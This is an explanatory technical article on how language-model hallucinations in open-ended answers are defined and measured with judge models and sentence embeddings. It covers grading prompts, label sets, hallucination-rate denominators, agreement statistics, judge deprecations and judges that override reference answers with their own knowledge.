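# Detecting hallucinations in open-ended answers with a judge model and sentence embeddings

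## What counts as a hallucination and how the method finds one

A hallucination is an answer from a language model that is plausible but incorrect. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing, and it will usually give a fluent answer to a factual question whether or not it has learned the fact. A person who knows the subject can catch false answers by reading them. But test sets contain thousands of questions, and each new model produces a new set of answers, so researchers use other programs to check most of them.

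The method checks free-text answers with two models. The first is a language model, called the judge, which reads the question, the answer and one or more reference answers (those the dataset records as correct) and returns a verdict. The second is a sentence-embedding model, an encoder that assigns a vector to a whole text, so that an answer's closeness to a reference can be measured. Neither model is much use without a definition of hallucination, and researchers don't all use the same one.

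### Plausible but incorrect

The wording comes from *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023), which describes question-answering systems that "hallucinate plausible but incorrect answers". In its example, InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, was asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975. It named Jack Nicholson and added a good deal of detail. Nicholson won in 1976, but the error can't be detected from how the answer reads.

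In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) define the term in nearly the same way, as a plausible falsehood. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, none in the right season. Formally, they divide the plausible responses to a question into errors and valid responses. A hallucination is a plausible response that contains at least one plausible falsehood. The everyday definition in Merriam-Webster, which Kalai and Vempala quoted in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), is similar in that the response must be plausible but false or misleading.

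An older definition, from research on automatic summarization, is based on whether the source document supports a summary, regardless of whether the summary is true. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) counted a summary as hallucinated if any part of it lacked support in the input document. They had trained annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and found hallucinations in more than 70% of them. One model added the year 2016 to its summary of an article about the London mayoral election. The year was correct, but it counted as a hallucination because the article never gave it. Over 90% of the material that the models added from outside the articles was wrong.

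Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, generalized the idea to text that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". They separated intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which cannot be confirmed or refuted from the source, and noted that extrinsic material is sometimes true and even helpful. They found no standard definition for question answering.

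The older definition is hard to apply to open-ended questions because they often have no source. They have a reference answer instead, which may be only one word long and so support almost nothing a model adds. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes reference faithfulness (the reference must support everything in the answer) from factual correctness (nothing in the answer may contradict the reference or be a false specific claim). The definition "plausible but incorrect" is based on factual correctness.

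*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as inconsistency with the model's training data or its input, and treats errors about the world as a separate problem of factuality. Suppose a model whose knowledge ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. Under this definition, the answer is out of date but not hallucinated, because it agrees with what the model learned. The distinction is reasonable for developers, since the two failures need different fixes. But a checker that has only a question and a reference answer can't apply it, because it has no access to the training data. If the reference answer is "Paris", the checker should flag "Tokyo" because it is plausible and incorrect.

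### Abstentions, vague answers and nonsense

An abstention, such as "I don't know", is not a hallucination because it makes no false claim about the subject, and Kalai and colleagues count it as a valid response. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else, an abstention scores the same as a confident error, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten prominent benchmarks they examined grade this way. An accuracy of 70% on such a test therefore doesn't show how much of the other 30% was false answers and how much was abstentions.

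A vague answer needs a little more care because it may be nearly useless and still true. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date, to illustrate that a bluffing model tends to be specific. Annotators for Valjakka and colleagues counted a vague or non-committal answer as a hallucination only if it contradicted the reference or contained a specific, checkable detail that was false.

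Ji and colleagues include nonsense, which is a different failure from error, in their definition of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues exclude it by considering only plausible strings, and they note that the best current models rarely produce it. An irrelevant answer falls somewhere between nonsense and error, because it makes sense and may not be false but doesn't address the question.

Researchers do not always keep these categories apart. The judge prompt in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) does. It counts an answer as a hallucination only if it responds directly to the question and conflicts with the reference, and it excludes admissions of ignorance. *DeMTS* (2026) counts even an output full of correct facts as hallucinated if it fails to answer the question, and its instructions provide for "I don't know" only when the reference says the question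 has no answer. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (2025) has its judge label each answer correct, incorrect or irrelevant, then treats everything except "correct" as a hallucination. The same answers from a cautious model would look far worse under the 2025 and 2026 prompts than under the 2024 one.

### What "plausible" means

People use "plausible" for at least three properties of an answer, and the properties can come apart.

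A hallucinated answer can read well. Ji and colleagues describe hallucinated text as seeming fluent and natural. The summaries that Maynez and colleagues studied also read well, including one that announced the election of "Nigel Goldsmith", who does not exist.

An answer may be plausible in the sense that it is the right kind of thing, such as a city when the question asks for a city or a date when it asks for a date. As Kalai and colleagues note, a question about someone's birthday has 364 possible wrong answers, and all of them are plausible in this sense.

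Finally, a false answer may be close in meaning to the true one. TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, contains many such answers. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) describes TruthfulQA's true and false answers as sharing vocabulary, entities and sentence frame, so they differ in little besides their truth.

For the question "What is the capital of Australia?", the answer "Sydney" has all three properties. "The Sydney Opera House" reads well and stays near the subject, but it names a building rather than a city. "Kangaroos are marsupials" is grammatical but lacks the other two properties.

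An embedding score can show at most whether an answer is the right kind of thing and how close it is in meaning to a reference. It compares the vector of the answer with the vector of a reference such as "Canberra", and may well reflect that both texts name an Australian city. It isn't meant to grade prose, and a one-word reference sets no standard of fluency. It also can't separate a hallucination from a sound answer, because that depends on whether the answer is true, and a false answer can be close in meaning to the reference.

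Kamalloo and colleagues use "plausible" in another sense, for a correct answer that is missing from the dataset's list. Their example is "Jicheng" for the former name of Beijing, where the list has "Peking".

### Why free text needs a grader

If every correct answer could be written only one way, a program could check answers without a judge by comparing strings. For a long time evaluators did roughly this with a measure called exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it matches a reference answer, ignoring capital letters, punctuation and articles.

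Kamalloo and colleagues measured how much exact-match scores differ from human judgment. They gathered answers from twelve systems to 301 questions from a standard collection and had people judge whether each answer was right. InstructGPT without worked examples scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgment. Exact match also ranked the systems in the wrong order. InstructGPT with worked examples had one of the lowest exact-match scores but ranked first by human judgment.

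They then sorted the 493 answers that people accepted and exact match rejected. About half (50.3%) meant the same as a reference but were worded differently. Others were either more specific or less specific than the reference, such as "1960" where the list gave a full date, or named a correct item that the list had left out. These systems are now outdated, but exact match still fails because models answer in sentences and datasets store short phrases.

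A looser string test, which accepts any answer that contains the reference, helps with the easy cases. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) uses this test and gives the example of a model that replies "Italian is the official language of Italy" when the reference is "Italian". A manual check found the test right in more than 95% of cases in English and more than 88% in the other languages tested, which is respectable for short factual answers. But if the reference is "Canberra", the test would accept "It is Sydney, not Canberra" and reject a correct description of Canberra that never names the city. Handling those cases requires comparing meaning, which is why the method uses a judge or an embedding.

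### The procedure in five steps

The Australian question, with the single reference "Canberra", is enough to show the whole method.

1. **Question and references.** The evaluator takes a question and its reference answers from a dataset. Several references are better than one, since each covers another acceptable phrasing. Some datasets supply known wrong answers as well. *CHORD* (2026), a recent detection method, keeps both lists from TruthfulQA and accepts an answer only if it agrees in meaning with a correct one and matches none of the incorrect ones. For Australia, "Sydney" would belong on the second list.

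2. **Answer.** The model under test answers in its own words. The settings matter more than one might expect. Valjakka and colleagues capped answers at 96 or 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), depending on the model, and answers that reached the cap broke off in the middle. Their annotators labeled these as they stood.

3. **Verdict.** The judge reads the question, the references and the answer, and returns a label. Kamalloo and colleagues used a very plain prompt in 2023, which set out the three texts and asked whether the candidate was correct. Valjakka and colleagues asked for a 0 or a 1, with 1 for a hallucination, and a number for the judge's confidence.

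4. **Embedding score.** An encoder turns the answer and each reference into vectors, and a program computes the cosine of the angle between the answer's vector and each of the others. The highest of these cosines is the embedding score. Two identical texts score 1. Some researchers turn the score directly into a label. *BEACON* (2026) treats an answer as correct if it scores above 0.85 against any reference and as hallucinated if it falls below, while conceding that similarity does not fully capture correctness. Valjakka and colleagues found cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.9 in earlier work, so an answer that scores 0.7 could be sound in one study and a hallucination in another.

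5. **Aggregation.** The evaluator counts the hallucinations and divides by the number of answers to get a hallucination rate.

Here are five possible answers, with the labels that a careful person would give them under the definition "plausible but incorrect".

| Answer | Exact match | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | yes | sound |
| "Sydney" | no | hallucination |
| "Canberra, where the federal parliament has sat since 1927" | no | sound, with a true extra detail |
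| "I don't know" | no | abstention, not a hallucination |
| "Kangaroos are marsupials" | no | irrelevant, not a hallucination |

The third answer is sound only because the date is right. Valjakka and colleagues discuss a similar case about France, in which the answer correctly names Paris but gives 1887 as the year the city was founded. They label it a hallucination because it includes a false detail, even though the main part of the answer is correct.

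One of the five answers is a hallucination, so the hallucination rate is 20%. Two are correct, which makes the accuracy 40%, and the other two, the abstention and the irrelevant sentence, are neither correct nor hallucinated. An evaluator who excludes those two because they don't attempt the question gets a rate of one in three, or 33%. A judge that flags every answer except the correct ones gives a rate of 60%, and one that also flags the correct answer with extra detail, because the reference doesn't mention that detail, gives 80%. These rates all describe the same five answers, so a published rate means little unless the rule for counting hallucinations is given with it.

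A single cut-off on the embedding score gives only two labels, but the table has more than two kinds of answer. "I don't know" is not close in meaning to "Canberra", so it would very probably be labelled a hallucination.

### Measuring the instruments' mistakes

Researchers test a judge by comparing its labels with people's. In this field, "positive" means "flagged as a hallucination", so a false positive is a sound answer that the judge flags, such as the one about the federal parliament. A false negative is a hallucination that the judge passes as sound. The false-positive rate is the share of sound answers that the judge flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of hallucinations that it misses.

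For example, Valjakka and colleagues had Llama-3-8B answer 300 questions, and a human annotator found hallucinations in 134 of the answers (44.7%). GPT-5-mini, acting as judge with a prompt that asked for factual correctness, made 15 false positives and 21 false negatives. The numbers of true positives and true negatives can be found by subtraction.

| | Human: hallucination | Human: sound | Total |
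|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: hallucination | 113 | 15 | 128 |
| Judge: sound | 21 | 151 | 172 |
| Total | 134 | 166 | 300 |

The judge's labels match the human's on 264 of 300 answers, or 88%. The false-positive rate is 15/166, about 9%, and the false-negative rate is 21/134, about 16%.

That 88% flatters the judge somewhat, because two raters who labeled at random would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

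κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. In the example, the human flags 134 of the 300 answers and the judge flags 128, so by chance they would both flag an answer with probability 0.447 × 0.427, or about 0.191, and both pass it with probability 0.553 × 0.573, or about 0.317. Adding these gives pₑ ≈ 0.508, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.508) / (1 − 0.508), or about 0.756. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A judge that passed every answer would agree with the human 55% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

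Human annotators do not reach a kappa of 1 either. When a second annotator independently labeled 300 of the study's 900 answers, the two people agreed on 90.3% of them, which gives a kappa of 0.808. On the TruthfulQA questions alone, kappa was 0.690. A judge's kappa should be compared with these values, and GPT-5-mini's in this example is fairly close to the overall one.

Kappa needs labels, but an embedding score is a number. A cut-off can turn the scores into labels, but the result then depends on the cut-off chosen. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this by considering every cut-off. As *DRIFT* (2026) explains, the curve plots the true-positive rate (here, the share of hallucinations caught) against the false-positive rate as the cut-off moves. The area is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspect than a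 randomly chosen sound answer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three sound answers have embedding scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two hallucinations have scores of 0.7 and 0.4. A lower score suggests a hallucination. The hallucination has the lower score in five of the six possible pairs of a hallucination and a sound answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An uninformative score would have an AUROC of 0.5.

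Values below 0.5 mean that the score tends to rank true and false answers in the wrong order. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* reports 0.365 for cosine similarity on TruthfulQA, because the false answers were closer to the question than the true ones. That test measured closeness to the question rather than to a reference answer, so it doesn't directly show how well the embedding score defined above works.

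The reliability of an AUROC also depends on the labels used to compute it. *BEACON* uses AUROC as its main measure and takes its labels from the cosine rule with the 0.85 cut-off, so a high value shows that a detector agrees with that rule, not necessarily that it finds false answers.

Studies of judges and embeddings often compare them with other automatic scores. ROUGE-L measures word overlap by finding the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. BERTScore matches the individual tokens of two texts by the similarity of their embeddings, whereas a sentence embedding represents each text as a whole. An entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, classifies whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

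## How a judge model grades an answer against references

The evaluator's program builds each request to the judge from a prompt template. The template's instructions stay the same for the whole test set and largely determine what the hallucination rate measures.

### What goes into the prompt

A short prompt for the Australian question might look like this:

```
Grade the candidate answer to the question.
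Each reference is a correct answer.

The judge model gives each response one of four labels. A response is CORRECT if it gives the information in at least one reference and nothing in it is false. It is INCORRECT if it makes a false claim in reply to the question, NOT_ATTEMPTED if it declines to answer or says it does not know, and IRRELEVANT if it makes no claim about what the question asks.

Question: What is the capital of Australia?
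References: Canberra
Known wrong answers: Sydney; Melbourne
Candidate answer: {answer}

End with one line: GRADE, a colon, and one label.
```

If the judge follows these definitions, "Canberra" is CORRECT and "Sydney" is INCORRECT. "I don't know" is NOT_ATTEMPTED, and "Kangaroos are marsupials" is IRRELEVANT.

The judge should also mark "Canberra, where the federal parliament has sat since 1927" as CORRECT, but it can't check the date by comparing texts. The reference gives only the city, so the judge has to rely on its training, and a judge that has learned the wrong date will flag a correct answer. Kamalloo and colleagues used a language model as a grader because it has some knowledge from training, which it needs to match "Jicheng" with "Peking".

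A list of known wrong answers is useful when the likely errors are predictable. *The Future of Facts* (2026) gives the judge one correct answer and one wrong answer to compare with the model's answer. The list can't include every wrong answer, so a judge with the prompt above would have to reject "Perth" because it conflicts with "Canberra".

Many prompts also include worked examples. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA test of short factual questions, gives the judge several graded answers to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. Later benchmarks have copied this prompt, sometimes with changes.

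Some evaluators edit the candidate answer before grading it. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, graded answers from Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that often ended by asking whether the user wanted to know more. They deleted these questions in case the judge replied to them instead of grading the answer.

### Getting a label out of the reply

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less probable one. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable token. Wang and colleagues set the temperature to zero to get consistent verdicts. This doesn't make the verdicts more accurate, and a judge that is wrong about an answer will probably be wrong about it every time.

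Grading the same response repeatedly at a high temperature can show where a judge model is uncertain. In *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, Google researchers Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) had the judge grade each response ten times at temperature 2.0, then read the responses whose grades varied most. The recurring cases were correct answers with extra information, numbers that were approximately right, claims that the information doesn't exist, and refusals that weren't quite explicit.

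The program then has to find the label in the reply. This is easy if the judge returns a single letter, as in *Cortex* (2026), whose prompt allows only A, B or C. If the judge writes its reasoning first, the label needs to be marked. *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025) has the judge end with a line containing "yes" or "no" between vertical bars, and *The Future of Facts* uses separate tags for the reasoning and the response. Without such a marker, a program that searches the reply for "CORRECT" will also find it inside "INCORRECT".

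The same output can mean different things in different studies. "Yes" means a correct answer in the prompt that Wang and colleagues used, but a factual mistake in *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale*. The letter C means "not attempted" in *Cortex* and "partially correct" in the prompt from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 questions from the company Artificial Analysis. The *AA-Omniscience* prompt includes instructions both to reply with the name of a grade and to return only a letter, so the program should accept either.

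Some of the judge's replies will contain no label, or two. Repeating the request at temperature zero will usually produce the same reply, so a retry needs a changed instruction, such as a reminder of the format. A person can label any replies that are still unreadable, or the evaluator can report them as ungraded. The program shouldn't assign a default label. If 30 replies in 1,000 are unreadable and the program counts everything except CORRECT as a hallucination, the measured hallucination rate may rise by as much as three percentage points, even if none of those 30 answers is false.

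### Label sets

The simplest label set is yes or no. Wang and colleagues gave the judge a question, a list of references and an answer, and had it reply only "Yes" or "No" to whether the answer was correct. This makes hallucinations hard to count, because "No" covers every way of failing to match the reference. For example, one question asks where the greasers, a gang in the novel *The Outsiders*, live, and the reference is "Tulsa, Oklahoma". A human labelled the answer "the East Side of town" as incorrect. That answer was incomplete rather than false, since the human accepted Bing Chat's answer, which named Tulsa and also put the greasers on the East Side.

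SimpleQA and its successors label each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. Vague answers generally count as not attempted. For instance, if the reference is 120,000 citations, the prompt from Haas and colleagues treats "more than 50k" as not attempted because that answer neither confirms nor contradicts the reference.

Jackson and colleagues add a fourth label, partially correct, for an answer that is accurate but at the wrong level of detail. If a question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place and the reference is 24.8, the answer "25" is partially correct.

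*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) provides lists of both true and false reference answers for every question. It counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so refusals and true but irrelevant remarks qualify. A model that answered every question with "No comment" would get a perfect score for truthfulness, so the paper also measures informativeness. The best model it tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. *CHORD* also labels explicit abstentions as truthful.

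Here are the labels that the five Canberra answers should receive under each set of definitions.

| Answer | Yes/no | SimpleQA Verified | AA-Omniscience | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | yes | correct | correct | truthful |
| "Sydney" | no | incorrect | incorrect | false |
| "Canberra, where the federal parliament has sat since 1927" | yes | correct | correct | truthful |
| "I don't know" | no | not attempted | not attempted | truthful |
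| "Kangaroos are marsupials" | no | not attempted | incorrect | truthful |

Irrelevant answers are hard to classify. SimpleQA Verified labels them "not attempted" because they leave out the information in the reference without contradicting it. AA-Omniscience reserves that label for answers that decline or ask for more context, and counts an answer that differs in meaning from the reference as incorrect. An evaluator who wants to count only plausible falsehoods needs either a separate label for irrelevant answers or a clear rule for which existing label they get.

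### The denominator

After the judge labels the answers, the evaluator must choose what to divide the number of incorrect answers by. This choice matters a lot for models that often abstain. The figures below are calculated from the results that Haas and colleagues reported for three models from 2025.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 55.3% | 50.9% | 19.2% |
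| Incorrect | 43.6% | 43.7% | 16.3% |
| Not attempted | 1.1% | 5.4% | 64.5% |
| Incorrect, as a share of attempted answers | 44.1% | 46.2% | 45.9% |
| Incorrect, as a share of all answers that were not correct | 97.5% | 89.0% | 20.2% |

Claude Opus 4 gave false answers to 16.3% of the questions, far fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro. But if the evaluator leaves out abstentions, Claude's rate nearly triples to 45.9%, slightly higher than Gemini's. Gemini almost never abstained, so its rate hardly changes.

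The hallucination rate over all answers measures how often a user who asked every question in the test would get a false answer. The rate over attempted answers shows how far to trust an answer once the model has given one. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark built on a knowledge graph, excludes abstentions from one of its two hallucination rates.

Jackson and colleagues use the denominator in the last row of the table. With *c* correct, *p* partially correct, *i* incorrect and *a* abstentions, they define

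hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate is useful for showing how often a model answers incorrectly when it doesn't give the right answer, but the name is easy to misread. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has a reported accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. The 81% applies only to the 61% of questions that the model didn't get right, so it answered about 49% of all questions incorrectly.

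Their main score, the Omniscience Index, avoids the problem by using every question as the denominator:

index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The index subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, and an abstention leaves the score unchanged. Oddly, a model that refused every question would score zero and would have placed fourth among the 36 models tested. If evaluators publish the count for each label, readers can calculate whichever of these measures they want.

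### From a trained judge to a prompted one

Lin and colleagues had people grade the answers in their main results. Because this was expensive, they also fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters to act as an automatic judge, called GPT-judge. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a task, in this case about 6,900 true and false reference answers and about 15,500 answers from models, each with a human label.

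GPT-judge classified an answer as true or false from the question and the answer, without references in its prompt, so it had to rely on what it had learned from its training examples. It matched human labels on 90–96% of answers from models that Lin and colleagues had held out of the training data. That is a good result for 2021, but the answers were all to TruthfulQA's own questions, so it doesn't show that the judge could grade answers to other questions.

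GPT-judge became unavailable when OpenAI withdrew Curie, the GPT-3 model it was built on. OpenAI's list of retired models, *Deprecations*, gives January 4, 2024 as the shutdown date for Curie and for models fine-tuned through the old service. The research institute Ai2 then trained and released two replacements based on Llama 2, a model with downloadable weights. One judges truthfulness and the other informativeness. Ai2 intends the truthfulness judge, *truthfulqa truth judge llama2 7B*, only for the TruthfulQA questions.

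By 2023 researchers could prompt a general model for a verdict instead of training a judge for each dataset. Two studies that year tested how well this worked, both with text-davinci-003 as the judge, which Kamalloo and colleagues call InstructGPT and Wang and colleagues call GPT-3.5.

Kamalloo and colleagues had two people judge each of the 1,490 distinct answers from their twelve systems. They could use a search engine but did not see which system an answer came from or whether it was a reference answer. They disagreed on 202 answers (13.6%), which a third person settled. The researchers then used Kendall's tau to compare each automatic method's ranking of the twelve systems with the ranking from the human judgments. Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The judge model scored 0.75 and exact match scored 0.23.

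The judge's accuracy figures were on average only 2.9 percentage points below the human ones, but some errors were larger, in both directions. For InstructGPT without worked examples, the judge marked 77.1% of answers correct and people marked 71.4%. With worked examples, the judge marked 67.8% correct and people 75.8%. The judge therefore ranked the two versions in the wrong order. It was also the same model that wrote these answers.

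The judge's errors on long answers are the most relevant to hallucination. People rejected 86 of the answers that InstructGPT gave without worked examples, and Kamalloo and colleagues couldn't attribute claims in 47 of these to any evidence. The judge accepted 30 of the 47, so its false-negative rate on InstructGPT's answers was at least 35% (30 of 86). GPT-4 accepted only 9 of the 47 with the same prompt, so the judge model, rather than the method, caused much of the weakness.

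Wang and colleagues built a larger dataset, EVOUNA, which contains human labels for five systems' answers to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. They removed questions whose answers change over time but kept some references with factual errors and graded answers against them. For most systems, this left 3,081 questions from Natural Questions and 485 from TriviaQA. The table shows how often each method agreed with the human labels on Natural Questions.

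| System that gave the answers | String match | GPT-3.5 as judge | Second human |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR + FiD (search plus a reading model) | 86.9% | 93.6% | 96.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.8% | 84.0% | 96.8% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 | 80.3% | 82.2% | 95.6% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | 83.2% | 83.4% | 96.6% |
| Bing Chat | 82.3% | 69.5% | 95.5% |

The judge did well on the short answers from DPR + FiD. On the chatbots' answers, it was about as good as a string match that checked whether a reference appeared anywhere in the answer, except on Bing Chat's answers, where it was much worse. Agreement was higher on TriviaQA, from 85.2% for Bing Chat to 96.1% for DPR + FiD, but the second human still did better on every system.

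The judge was too strict with Bing Chat. It accepted only 54.1% of the answers to Natural Questions, while people accepted more than 78%, so most of its errors were rejections of correct answers. Kamalloo and colleagues had found the same judge too lenient with long answers from InstructGPT. The two studies differed in both prompts and systems, so they don't show why the judge was too strict in one and too lenient in the other. They do show that a judge's error rates on one system's answers may not apply to another's.

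Both studies used old models, so neither can show how accurate a current judge is. In the example from Valjakka and colleagues, GPT-5-mini agreed with a human annotator 88% of the time. This result is more relevant today, although the questions and the definition of an error were different.

### Graders in current benchmarks

Recent benchmarks of factual knowledge mostly use a prompt adapted from SimpleQA's, with a newer judge model. *SealQA* (2025), which tests models that can search the web, uses GPT-4o mini. Haas and colleagues use a fixed version of GPT-4.1 (gpt-4.1-2025-04-14) to grade answers to the 1,000 questions they kept from SimpleQA's 4,326.

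They also revised the prompt to handle patterns that had confused the judge. In the old prompt, they told the judge to accept a number that was correct to the last significant figure. Now each numerical reference includes an acceptable range. For example, the reference for the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 is 8,282, with a range of 8,199 to 8,365, so an answer of 8,333 changed from incorrect to correct. An answer that lists several guesses gets credit only if it settles on the right one. If it settles on none, it counts as not attempted.

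Under another revised rule, the judge grades only the part of an answer that directly addresses the question and ignores extra information unless it contradicts the reference. This makes grading more consistent. But if the question asks for Australia's capital, the judge should then accept "Canberra, where the federal parliament has sat since 1827", even though the date is a century too early. The prompt works for measuring whether a model knows a particular fact, but it will undercount hallucinations if false details also matter.

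*KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean benchmark, found that the SimpleQA judge returned "not attempted" too often. It moved three kinds of answer to "incorrect": refusals with an invented excuse (such as a false statement that there are no clear records), irrelevant answers and gibberish. Haas and colleagues would usually count a refusal with an invented excuse as not attempted. The Korean rule fits the definition "plausible but incorrect" better for these refusals, because the model has made a false claim about the world. But an evaluator who reads "incorrect" as "hallucinated" will overcount hallucinations, because the label also covers irrelevant answers and gibberish.

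*Cortex* also defines "incorrect" broadly, using the three SimpleQA labels but counting incomplete answers as "incorrect". A model that correctly gives only one of two requested names has made no false claim, but it receives the same label as a model that invented both.

Jackson and colleagues chose the September 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview because it agreed with manual grading better than GPT-5 and two open models did. They don't report how high the agreement was. Their prompt keeps the significant-figure rule, but some of its examples are hard to reconcile with it. The prompt accepts 1.75 for a height of 1.73 m. It also accepts "100.2 million" where the reference is 100 million, but treats "28.1 million" as only partially correct where the reference is 28. This leaves it unclear which example applies in similar cases. Haas and colleagues corrected the height example, which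 now accepts 1.74 and gives a range that includes it.

### When the judge is withdrawn

Nobody can now repeat the 2023 experiments through OpenAI's standard service, because OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003 on the same day as Curie. OpenAI scheduled its chat model gpt-3.5-turbo for a later shutdown, on October 23, 2026. The model was no longer on OpenAI's November 2026 list of upcoming shutdowns, so the shutdown presumably went ahead. OpenAI sometimes offers dedicated capacity for a retired model, but few researchers are likely to arrange that to check an old paper.

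Fixed versions of a model can disappear earlier. OpenAI withdrew gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 in September 2024, and a user of OpenAI's community forum has since asked whether anyone has archived outputs from it.

More recent judges have the same problem. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5-mini on December 11, 2026, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini on January 14, 2027. These shutdowns would make the judges for SimpleQA Verified and SealQA unavailable less than two years after those benchmarks appeared.

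If researchers saved the old answers, a new judge can grade them, but this produces a new measurement. A drop in the hallucination rate from 30% to 25% may come entirely from the change of judge. Researchers can check this by having both judges grade the same answers while the old one still works, ideally with human labels for a sample. Human labels stay usable, so researchers can still test a judge released this year against the ones in EVOUNA. For new work, it helps to publish the exact model version, the full prompt and every raw reply along with the rate. A judge with downloadable weights, such as Ai2's, is safer still because anyone who keeps a copy can run it again.

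## Systematic errors of judge models

Judge models tend to repeat the same kinds of mistake, so grading more answers doesn't average the mistakes out. For example, a judge will overcount hallucinations if it rejects correct answers that conflict with what it learned in training, and undercount them if it accepts every answer containing the right name.

### Knowledge that overrides the reference

A judge gets information about the correct answer from the reference in its prompt and from its training. If the two disagree, the judge is supposed to follow the reference, but many judges don't. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured this by replacing correct references with wrong ones.

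The experiment used 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open (real search queries), PopQA (facts about people and things of varying fame) and SciQ (school science), and about 450 from FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time. For each question, GPT-4o wrote one sentence that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with a swapped reference. Each judge graded both sentences against both references, using the SimpleQA prompt at temperature zero. A verdict counted as right if it followed the reference in the prompt. For example, one question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the swapped reference is "Bing Russell" instead of "Shere Khan". A judge given the swapped reference should accept the sentence that names Bing Russell.

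A random swap takes another answer of the same type from the dataset. A plausible swap uses a believable wrong answer from GPT-5, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for what makes up Iceland. The table shows the accuracy of seven of the thirteen judges on SciQ, where accuracy generally dropped most. Each kind of swap has its own column for original references because the judges graded different wrong answers for each.

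| Judge | Random: original reference | Random: swapped reference | Plausible: original reference | Plausible: swapped reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 98.7% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 84.7% | 69.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
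| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |

After random swaps, GPT-4o came close to rejecting everything. It accepted only 14% of the sentences that matched the swapped reference and rejected about 86% of those that didn't. A judge that rejected everything would score 50% on this test. Qwen-2.5-72B more often graded by its own knowledge, accepting about 77% of the sentences that were true but contradicted the reference in its prompt.

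Several results suggest that the judge's knowledge causes these errors. Lee and colleagues took the questions that a judge answered differently from the original reference and used the judge's answer as the swapped reference. On NQ-Open, the gap between original and swapped references then nearly disappeared. The gap was larger when the swapped reference was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. It was smaller for facts that change quickly, which a judge is less likely to have learned firmly.

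Lee and colleagues conclude that a larger model doesn't solve the problem, and among the Qwen models the larger one sometimes did worse. But in their own tests GPT-5 did much better than that conclusion suggests, losing at most 2.8 percentage points on any dataset with either kind of swap. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B, which works through intermediate steps before it replies, also lost far less than the ordinary version. The fixed version of GPT-4.1 that grades SimpleQA Verified lost 41 points on SciQ after random swaps and 16 after plausible ones.

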